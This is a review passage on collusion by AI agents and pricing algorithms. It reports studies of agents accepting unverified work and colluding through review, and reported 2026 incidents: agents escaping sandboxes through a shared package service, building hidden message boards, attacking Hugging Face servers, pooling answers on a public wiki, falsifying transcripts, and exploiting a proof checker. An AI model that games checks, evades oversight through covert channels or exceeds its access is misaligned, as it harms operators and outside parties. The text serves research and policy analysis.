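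A designer could try to fix the incentive by adding a penalty for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues work out how large it would have to be. Let a correct verdict earn 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. Accepting blind still pays better as long as

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.87 the penalty has to exceed about 11, and at p = 0.95 it has to exceed 36, so a penalty that works today would become too small once the agents got better at their tasks.

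### Removing the reward, the partner or the memory

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examines what keeps the behaviour going once it has started. Pairs of agents played a shorter version of the game, with code tasks and two rounds of messages, until both agents had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono then saved each pair's history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted, for 15 pairs per model.

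| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
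| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted together, so the reward was necessary to start the behaviour. Once started, the behaviour continued without rewards in most pairs, even after the notice told agents that rewards had ended and that the verification protocol was unchanged. At that point neither verdict earned a reward, and the only reason to go back to rejecting was a rule that the agents had already learned to ignore. The result depends on the task. In a small pilot with database questions, the behaviour continued in only 1 of 25 GPT-6-Luna episodes after the same notice.

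The unexplained penalty is a weaker test than it looks, because accepting and rejecting score the same in most episodes. When the partner's work is correct, an agent that accepts earns 10 points and loses 10, and an agent that rejects earns nothing. An agent that tried going back to the rule would therefore rarely have seen any benefit. The audit message, which named the violation, had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna but a small one on the other two models.

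The zeros for replacing one agent are also misleading on their own. When the reward stopped, the pair's rate fell to zero because the newcomer never accepted unverified work. But the agent that stayed kept accepting it in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. Within five episodes, 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one experienced agent had accepted together twice, compared with 4 of 15 pairs of two new agents. For GPT-6-Luna the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. All DeepSeek pairs relapsed either way. Pairs still relapsed in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different model.

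Frozen Q-learners lost most of their coordination when they met an unfamiliar partner. Cahyono's agents, however, had learned to accept a summary as good enough evidence, and they did so with whichever partner they had.

Once the reward had stopped, wiping both memories ended the behaviour in every pair, but removing part of the memory often did not. GPT-6-Luna returned to the rule when Cahyono deleted its past chats, while DeepSeek kept accepting in almost every episode whichever part he deleted. The private notes had predicted the first violation well in the original game, but deleting them made little difference in any model, presumably because the same lesson was by then available elsewhere in the record.

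In the last variation, Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. The other agent, which had been accepting almost everything, accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 cases for the three models, out of 45 each. Since all of the planted work was faulty, the test can't show whether the agent read carefully or rejected everything. But it did stop accepting work blindly at once, without anyone having to catch the agents first.

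### Training agents to wait for the evidence

Luo and colleagues kept the game unchanged and retrained the agents. Their method, PROVE, rewards a verdict according to the evidence behind it. If the log has arrived, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. If it has not, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, whether or not the partner's work was correct. Accepting without the log is therefore worse than rejecting at every value of p. The agents still see the original points and feedback but never the new reward, which is used only to adjust the model during training.

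Half of the training used a version of the game in which the logs could be sent. Without that version, a model could do perfectly well by rejecting everything.

The method also rewards each step for the result it influences. A private note, for example, receives the same reward as the agent's next verdict, and the steps in which an agent solves its own task earn 1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. After four rounds of training without this reward for solving tasks, the agents solved 80.8 per cent of them, compared with 86.7 per cent with it and 85.8 per cent for the untrained model.

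The full training took 192 six-episode games with Qwen3.6-27B. On ten task sequences that the model had not trained on, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent. Task success was 87.0 per cent before training and 86.5 per cent after, a difference well within the margin of error. The improvement held in the four episodes beyond the training length, and also when the researchers reworded the rule.

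Training worked even when an agent's partner was untrained. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent for an untrained agent in the same position. The untrained partner hardly changed, at 69.0 per cent, so the trained agent's better conduct did not spread to it. Training is still useful to a company that controls only one of the agents.

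After training, the agents still responded to the feedback, but less often. When contradicted, they wrote a note relaxing the rule 32 per cent of the time, down from 78 per cent. They acted on such a note in the next episode 9 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent.

Whether the reviews became more useful is less clear. With the message limit in place, the trained agents rejected 25 of 26 faulty pieces of work, but they also rejected 164 of 174 correct ones, so the operator could learn almost nothing about quality from a rejection. With the limit lifted, the published percentages work out to 8 of 26 faulty pieces rejected before training and 13 of 28 after, a much smaller gain. PROVE made the agents obey the rule, but most of its apparent success at catching bad work comes from the setting with the message limit, where obeying the rule meant rejecting everything.

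The results also come from one game and one model. The trained model had the lowest rate of any tested, but the others had not been trained for the game. The method requires a check, outside the agents' control, that the evidence has arrived. Luo and colleagues compared text, which works for a log but would not work for a rule such as "accept only if the argument is convincing".

### Agents rewarded for passing bad code

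No agent in the verification game gains from faulty work, since accepting it costs points. In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, Za, Panos and colleagues (2025) instead gave agents an incentive to get backdoored code, which contains a deliberately hidden weakness, past their reviewers. Over ten rounds, six of seven models submitted impaired code in between 34.9 and 75.9 per cent of attempts, while GPT-5 did so in at most 10 per cent.

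Those figures measure sabotage by individual agents. The evidence of coordination comes from the saboteurs' choice of reviewers. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families chose another saboteur 29.2 to 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. The preference is modest, and Za and colleagues describe it only as possible coordination. But an agent that picks a reviewer likely to ignore sabotage is trying to defeat the review. It is hard to say the same of two agents that accept work they have good reason to believe is correct. Repairing the message channel would not help here either, because a saboteur would still gain from getting the code through review.

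### Rule-bending or collusion

A reader could object that the agents' behavior in the verification game isn't collusion, because the rule is impossible to satisfy in any useful way, the work is usually correct, and many sensible employees would do the same.

The incentives support the objection. A cartel has to deter its members from cheating, but in this game accepting benefits an agent regardless of what its partner does. An agent needs no promise from its partner or threat of punishment to accept, and it would have the same incentive if the two had never exchanged a message.

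Agents working alone also break rules of this kind. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave single agents coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. The agents had to follow the specification, but their work was accepted only if it passed every test. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of episodes and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that procurement chatbots running on twelve models broke a regulation when they faced financial incentives or pressure from managers.

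Human reviewers may also become more lenient over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in their earlier reviews to 36.8 per cent in their later ones, and they wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. The researchers could not rule out that the code had improved over the period, but the rise does not suggest that the reviewers were colluding with the software.

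Cahyono also tested whether GPT-6-Luna agents would lie to protect each other. An auditor asked them whether their partner had sent the complete log, and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if they said no. The agents told the truth all 60 times, even though they had accepted the partner's work in 50 of those cases. Cahyono considers the first violations a reasonable adaptation, and thinks the real problem is that violations continue after the reward has stopped.

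The prompt told agents to maximise their reward while complying with the verdict policy, so the policy came first, and the objection goes too far if it treats the rule as unclear. Rzeczpospolita quotes a Qwen3.8-27B agent that noted it ought to reject, decided the instruction was only a guideline, and accepted to raise its score. The harm is also real. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, untrained agents under the message limit accepted 21 of 26 faulty pieces of work, and an operator who trusted those reviews would have used the faulty work they accepted.

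Whether ignoring the rule counts as collusion depends on how the agents came to do it. Two Gemini agents that agree in the chat to waive the rule for 20 points are colluding explicitly. An agent that relaxes its standard after watching its partner profit is a borderline case of tacit collusion. Two Claude agents that separately decide to ignore the rule are not coordinating, even though the outcome is the same. The 93.6 per cent figure includes all three cases, so it overstates how often the agents colluded and is a better measure of how often the review failed.

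The game also lacks an "I could not check this" verdict, which an honest reviewer would want. Under the rule, a rejection means that the evidence is missing, but the scoring treats it as a claim that the work is wrong. Ozer and Nti tried something close to this option by telling their agents that the specification took priority over the tests and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. Cheating fell to zero across all 280 episodes. They added this condition after seeing their main results, so it needs repeating, but changing the instructions is a much simpler remedy than retraining a model.

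### The part played by the message limit

In this game, the limit on message length helped to cause the problem. Messages were too short for the logs that the rule required as evidence, but long enough for a summary or a proposed deal. Raising the limit from 200 to 400 characters did not help, because the logs still did not fit. Untrained pairs accepted without the log in 51.7 per cent of the first six episodes at 400 characters, compared with 43.3 per cent at 200.

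Removing the limit altogether allowed the untrained agents in the study by Luo and colleagues to comply by sending complete logs, but they still accepted work without an exact copy of the log in 47.5 per cent of verdicts. Some had received a complete copy with slightly different formatting, and a more lenient comparison lowered the figure to 35.0 per cent. An operator who wants verified work therefore has to let agents send the full evidence and check that it arrived before counting an acceptance.

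## Pricing software in real markets

Economists who study pricing software in real markets usually see only the prices. They have to infer which program set each price and what sellers would have charged if they were competing, both of which a researcher knows in a laboratory market. Their best evidence comes from German petrol stations, online retailers and American apartment buildings, and the software seems to weaken competition differently in each.

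### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government database in real time. The aim was to help drivers find cheap fuel, but the data also let each station track its rivals' prices. AI pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the price records to test how the software affected competition.

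Stations don't announce that they have bought such software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how each one set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four authors, describe the method in a summary with the same title. The four markers were how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. For each marker, the researchers found the week with the clearest break from earlier behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if the breaks in at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test. A break at a single station could have many other causes, but most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, which is good evidence that the test detects the software.

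Comparing adopters with other stations would still be misleading, because an ambitious new manager might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that makes adoption more likely but should not otherwise affect a station's margins. They chose the adoption decision of the brand's headquarters, which can subsidise the software or train staff whatever the conditions at a particular station. They could not observe that decision either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

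Using this method, Clark and Ershov estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average. Only stations with nearby competitors gained. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. The size of this increase is less certain than its direction, as Ershov gives it as 30 per cent in a summary for MSI's webinar *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024).

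The difference between these markets is the most informative part of the study. Software that only predicted demand better should also help stations with no competitors, but those stations gained nothing. In an earlier version of the study, Assad and colleagues (2021) found that the highest prices at these stations fell. The comparison also helps answer the objection to the instrument that a brand may have changed its general pricing policy when it introduced the software. Such a change would probably have raised margins at its isolated stations as well.

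The 2021 version also reports that margins did not start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. When both stations in a two-station market used it, each became more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The researchers conclude that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

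This resembles the punishment Calvano and colleagues saw in simulated sellers but is milder, because a station that matches a price cut removes the advantage of cutting without making the rival worse off than before. Stations could also match prices without AI, as Shell had done in Germany under a policy it introduced in 2015.

### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) studies large online retailers, some of which can change prices much more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals. It shows that this difference in speed can raise prices even if every seller is competing as hard as it can.

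Differences in how often sellers reprice can raise prices, as in the market used earlier to explain faulty demand estimates. Each seller's sales are 2.5 − its own price + 0.4 × the rival's price, and production is free. If both sellers choose at the same time, they charge 1.56 and earn 2.44 each. If one instead reprices every hour and the other once a week, the fast seller will always charge the most profitable price given the slow seller's price, which is 1.25 + 0.2 × that price. The slow seller knows that if it raises its price by 1, the fast seller will raise its own by 0.2, so it will lose fewer customers than if the fast seller's price stayed fixed. It therefore charges 1.63, and the fast seller charges 1.58. Profits rise to 2.45 for the slow seller and 2.48 for the fast one.

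That increase is small, but the fast seller can do better by committing its program to a different rule. If the program always matches the slow seller's price, the slow seller can never undercut it for long. The slow seller then does best by charging 2.08, the monopoly price, and each seller earns 2.60. The fast seller could earn 2.78 for a while by dropping to 1.67, so the monopoly price lasts only if its program keeps matching.

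Neither seller has to learn anything, and the slower one responds as best it can to the other's predictable pricing rule. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that this threat is in some respects more serious than collusion, because one firm with a better algorithm can start it alone and it can occur under a wider range of market conditions.

The German results don't fit this explanation well, because margins did not change when only one of two stations adopted the software. This may be because petrol stations already changed their prices several times a day and could all see one another's prices, so the software gave a lone adopter less of an advantage than a fast online retailer has over a slow one.

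### Repricing on Amazon

Many smaller sellers on Amazon rent repricing tools that follow simple rules, such as charging one cent less than the cheapest competitor. Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that these tools lowered prices at first. Sellers that started using them cut their own prices by 16.93 per cent, and market prices fell by 9.67 per cent.

The companies that sell the tools had a reason to stop this undercutting, because it was reducing their customers' margins. They developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to get competitors to follow. Suppose two programs have undercut each other from $20 to $12. Overnight, when few people are buying, one program returns to $20. The other is set to charge a cent less than its rival, so it jumps to $19.99. Prices then fall again over the following days, but customers pay much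 more on average than if prices had stayed at $12. The first seller loses only a few hours of slow sales. Musolff finds that resetting does lead competitors to raise their prices.

Klein's Q-learners fell into similar cycles when they took turns setting prices, but on Amazon people designed and advertised the price rises. An article in The Sling reports that the tools' vendors openly promise to "avoid price wars". It also finds no obvious exchange of private data between sellers, who see only limited information about their competitors.

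The cycles make the overall effect on buyers hard to judge. Buyers gain from the software if most sellers only undercut, but they may lose that gain and more if enough sellers reset. The price drop that Musolff measured when sellers first adopted the tools may therefore not be a good guide to later prices.

### One adviser for competing landlords

Competitors can also coordinate through a company that advises them all, which economists call hub-and-spoke collusion. The best-known case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords across the United States. A 2022 ProPublica investigation drew attention to the company, and the federal government and several states sued it in August 2024. They later added six property management companies as defendants.

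The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords gave RealPage private information about rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy, and that two of its products used this information to recommend rents to competing landlords. The products allegedly had rules called guardrails, which overrode the model's ordinary recommendation in ways that tended to push rents up. The statement also alleges that landlords who used the software met to discuss pricing strategies, sometimes using private data, and that RealPage monopolised the market for such software.

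A program of this kind can raise prices by taking competitors' profits into account. Suppose one adviser sets both prices in the two-seller market above and gives some weight to the rival's profit when it chooses each seller's price. Prices then rise, as they did with faulty demand estimates, from 1.56 if the adviser ignores the rival's profit to 1.79 at half weight and 2.08 if it treats the two sellers as one firm. According to *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), Calder-Wang and Kim found that a common pricing algorithm in rental housing takes competitors' profits into account.

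As in any cartel, a landlord could earn more by undercutting the others, so the adviser needs a way to discourage landlords from rejecting its advice. The RealPage settlement addresses both that discouragement and the shared data.

### The RealPage settlement and the company's defence

RealPage and the federal government proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under its terms, the software may generally use only the landlord's own private data and public information when it recommends a rent. RealPage can train its models on other landlords' data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It may not train its existing models to distinguish areas smaller than a state, and its future models may not use private data to distinguish areas smaller than the whole country. These restrictions make it harder to recover what a particular competitor is charging now.

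RealPage must also let landlords reject its recommendations, and each landlord must choose its own settings for accepting them automatically. Any limit on rent increases must apply equally to decreases. The company may no longer survey landlords for private market data or help them discuss pricing strategies based on such data. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend that period by up to 18 months.

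A federal judge in North Carolina approved RealPage's antitrust settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) includes the states that sued, while WSOC-TV describes the settlement as an agreement with the federal government only. The judge had already approved a settlement with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, according to Courthouse News. The latest landlord to settle was LivCor, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026), published in July.

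Under the settlement, RealPage pays no financial penalty and admits no wrongdoing. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reports that the company had already made the required changes. RealPage has also argued publicly that landlords are free to reject its recommendations and that the software recommends lower rents as well as higher ones. Even if both points are true, the software could still keep rents higher than they would otherwise be, including when the market is falling.

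Some economists think shared data could help renters. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, argue that landlords who know how full their rivals' buildings are compete harder, because they respond to actual conditions instead of average ones. They add that landlords gain less from colluding when buildings are nearly full, because a landlord with few empty units couldn't take many tenants from a rival even by competing. This is a reasonable defence of sharing occupancy data, but a weaker defence of guardrails that push rents up or a program that gives weight to competitors' profits.

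Removing the private data may not make competitors independent either. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* studied companies that prepare bids for the owners of grid batteries, and found that bids prepared by the same company moved together more than bids prepared by different ones. The gap widened after a July 2025 reform gave everyone better information about the state of the electricity market. Bidders that use the same program can therefore react alike to public news. The owners also held back more electricity than their own profit would justify, unless they had surprisingly high hidden costs. This is some evidence of weaker competition, though it depends on the accuracy of the paper's estimate of the value of saving electricity for later.

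### Why a hub is a warning

A hub solves several problems that make cartels hard to run. Landlords don't have to negotiate rents or communicate with one another, because each only sends data to RealPage and receives a recommendation. The hub also learns which landlords charge less than it recommended, while the landlords may not know who else participates. Clark and Ershov note that third parties have helped cartels coordinate and share information this way in other industries.

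The same danger exists in any system that places one component between rivals. A mediator that reads every message between AI agents to stop them colluding would know all their private plans. If its designer rewarded it for keeping all the agents satisfied, it might steer them towards higher prices without passing on any messages. The RealPage settlement deals with this danger mainly by limiting the data the hub can use when it gives advice. The government also added a human monitor, which suggests it did not expect the data limits to be enough.

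### The requirement of an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In most other jurisdictions, a violation also requires an agreement or something close to one. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that decides on its own to use pricing software would not break the competition laws of most jurisdictions, even if the software then learned to collude tacitly.

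Competition authorities focus on communication between firms because high prices can have innocent causes and nobody can observe the strategy a manager has in mind. Requiring communication leaves out most of the conduct described above. Two petrol stations whose separately purchased programs follow each other's price cuts have made no agreement, nor has an Amazon seller that raises its price hoping others will follow. A column in Mint raised the opposite concern in 2026, that legal doctrine may reach too far when applied to AI agents. For example, a court that inferred an agreement from matching prices could punish firms that had only responded to the same increase in costs.

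Antitrust law is easier to apply to a hub because every user has a contract with it. The government accused the landlords of agreeing to share private information through RealPage and to align their prices by using its software. But RealPage agreed to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) without a trial or a decision on any issue of fact or law. Claims about shared software are weaker when competitors do not pool their data. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels, holding that their separate licences for the same pricing software did not in themselves restrain competition between them.

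State legislators have since gone further. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", meaning those that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The law prohibits using one in an agreement to restrain trade and coercing anyone into adopting its recommended price. Plaintiffs can now bring a case under California's competition law without first presenting facts that tend to rule out independent action. But they still have to show an agreement or coercion, and two sellers whose programs come from different vendors and share nothing may fall outside the law.

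New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, applies only to housing. It prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that collects information from several owners and recommends rents to them, if they know what the software does or recklessly disregard it. Because using the software is itself the violation, it matters much less whether the landlords had an understanding with each other. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech because it also covers advice based on public data.

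Neither law deals with programs that collude without a hub. Like Calvano and colleagues, Clark and Ershov suggest testing such programs for retaliation, and they would do so before firms use them. They argue that this is easier than examining human strategies because the rules are in the code, which is true of a repricing tool with a few written rules. But a neural network's pricing rule is spread across its parameters, so an authority would have to infer it from the program's behaviour.

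### What field data cannot show

The German researchers do not know which program any station used. Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, whose software many German stations adopted. If two neighbouring stations shared a supplier, their higher margins could come from that supplier acting as a hub; if they did not, tacit collusion would be more likely. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to take a census of the software that stations use. A census would also show how many of the 20 per cent were real adopters, since a station could change its prices more often and respond faster without buying software.

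Whether the software learned to collude is just as uncertain. The delay of about a year fits programs that improve with experience, but even Frick's neural-network sellers would have needed about six years of hourly price changes to learn to collude, and the original Q-learners far longer. Suppliers train their programs on past data first, which could close some of the gap. The delay could also have occurred because station managers took a year to trust the software and stop overriding it, or because the suppliers changed its settings.

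Nobody can observe what prices would have been without the software, so every estimate depends on the comparison the researchers chose. Between the 2021 version of the German study and the accepted one, the share of stations counted as adopters fell from about 30 to 20 per cent, and the average effect on margins rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Statistical screens can direct investigators to suspicious markets, but they face the same problem. In the two-seller market, a price of 1.79 could come from a shared adviser that gives half weight to the rival's profit, or from two independent programs that ignore each other's prices and misestimate demand. An investigator would need the programs, their data or the sellers' records to tell which.

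## Unauthorized coordination among AI agents in 2026

Three cases of unauthorized coordination among AI agents became public between July and September 2026, none of them from a test for collusion. In two, OpenAI's agents built message boards that the company had not given them. In the third, agents at Google DeepMind spread a way of cheating through their official channels, and other agents used the same channels to object.

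### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted ExploitGym, a series of hacking tests. Each AI agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agents found that they could leave messages for one another there.

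The main message board began on the evening of 8 July with a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

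The agents had a common incentive because many of their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, so a general way to fool the scorer would help every agent in that position. One agent's pass apparently took nothing away from another's, so the group did not need threats to hold together, unlike a price cartel, which has to stop its members from undercutting one another.

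Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have received full marks on the first night, but they spent days trying to fool it.

Agents organised much of this work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents looked for others with little computing budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks but would teach the other agents something about the scorer. Several of these recruits crashed their own runs.

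The episode fits the definition of explicit collusion used here. The agents coordinated through messages, in pursuit of a higher score, at the expense of OpenAI's test and of an outside company. It fits the stricter definition by Foxabbott and colleagues less well, since that one requires every colluder to gain. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, and the volunteers gave up what chance they had. (The recruiters argued that an agent that had already seen its flag would fail anyway and had nothing to lose.)

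### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their explanation better accounts for why hundreds of agents joined, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. OpenAI's explanation fits some of what the agents took, including a private archive from a similar test. The agent that handed out so many assignments had a third motive. It hoped Hugging Face's systems might run the programs it had to break into, but lost interest when others found no sign of this.

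The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the shared research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. The same report describes training as a fourth cause, which makes the behaviour less surprising. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models had sometimes used improvised channels to help one another during training, which had reinforced the habit.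 OpenAI believes the habit grew out of practice with an official collaboration tool, where helping other agents is the right thing to do. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kinds rose sharply.

The board's history is also evidence against the description "unexpected". Agents had been leaving one another notes in the same service since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the board. The agents had a new board within two days of the tests restarting. OpenAI says its incident response leaders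 did not recognize the significance of the messages at the time.

The messages did not lead to the discovery of the attack either. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. Three days later, a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate activity in its own systems, and it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. The credentials matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

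### What the investigators could not settle

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied. These problems affect their account of the motive more than their counts, because they could check the counts against the board.

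The agents had falsified entries in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they might have missed better forgeries. They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, the board's earlier history in training, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

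It is also unclear how far the agents thought they were disobeying. Once on the board, they received requests and assignments that they may have taken for legitimate instructions, and a researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Whether they knew they were disobeying would matter if collusion required intent, but it doesn't change the effect on Hugging Face.

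### A message board on a public wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Their group, the Nightingale Collective, had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German-language programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks, while Fortune (2026) puts the period at roughly two months.

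The agents were supposed to answer difficult research questions by reading the web, without writing anything to it. The group's own report describes this as a retrieval task, though Ars Technica thought it was probably a hacking test. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), an issue of a newsletter by a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, quotes the report's account of the agents' posts. The agents asked for answers, pooled results and exchanged ways around their restrictions, using one another's work to cheat.

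The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI for two main reasons, neither of which would be enough without confirmation. First, the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, though anyone could have typed that. Second, about 98.5 per cent of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI uses Azure heavily, but so do many other companies. The researchers also reported that the posting dropped steeply a day after OpenAI found out about it.

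OpenAI then removed most of the doubt in a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, which described the "wiki incident" as one in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites". The company said it had historically treated misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intended) as a question for research publications, and that it was past time to set standards for disclosing incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised a framework within weeks.

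The wiki is a clearer case of explicit collusion than the Hugging Face attack, because the agents got what they were after. Agents that copied answers avoided having to search for them. As a result, OpenAI's test no longer measured how well its agents could search, and the wiki's owner was left with thousands of unwanted pages. Self-interest is a better explanation for reading the wiki than for posting on it, because an agent that posts an answer helps later agents but gains nothing unless another agent helps it in return. The inclination to help peers that Wijk and colleagues saw in July would explain the posts, although a later article in Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers who found the wiki believe a separate group of agents used it.

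Outsiders discovered this case from traces that the agents could not fully remove. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. After their report came out, other people began to look, and Fortune reported twelve further sites. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, found messages on at least ten sites, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Volunteers were still finding more a week after the report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). OpenAI's statement does not establish that its agents wrote all of these messages, so each new site needs its own evidence.

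### Cheats and whistleblowers at DeepMind

A day before the wiki report appeared, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. Clark, The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* and tbreak all describe the study in detail. The researchers wanted to see how 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro would collaborate on 71 mathematical problems. A program checked the proofs. The agents had a public board, private messages and a library that automatically published every accepted proof. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that cheating would earn zero credit.

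After 57 minutes the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the checking program that let false proofs pass. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents "solved" the remaining 34. The set included conjectures that mathematicians have not proved, so this result should have looked suspicious to anyone watching.

The agents fell into four groups. Nine per cent used the exploit freely, 5 per cent refused at first and then gave in, 24 per cent refused and objected, and 62 per cent never noticed it. Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 24 turned it down. All the agents ran on the same model with the same core instructions, so agents that share both do not necessarily behave alike.

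The agents that gave in had watched others cheat without consequence, and one concluded that the threat of zero credit was a bluff. They were also losing problems to rivals, because each problem went permanently to whichever agent submitted a proof first. An honest agent could spend a long time on a real proof and see a rival claim the problem with a fake one.

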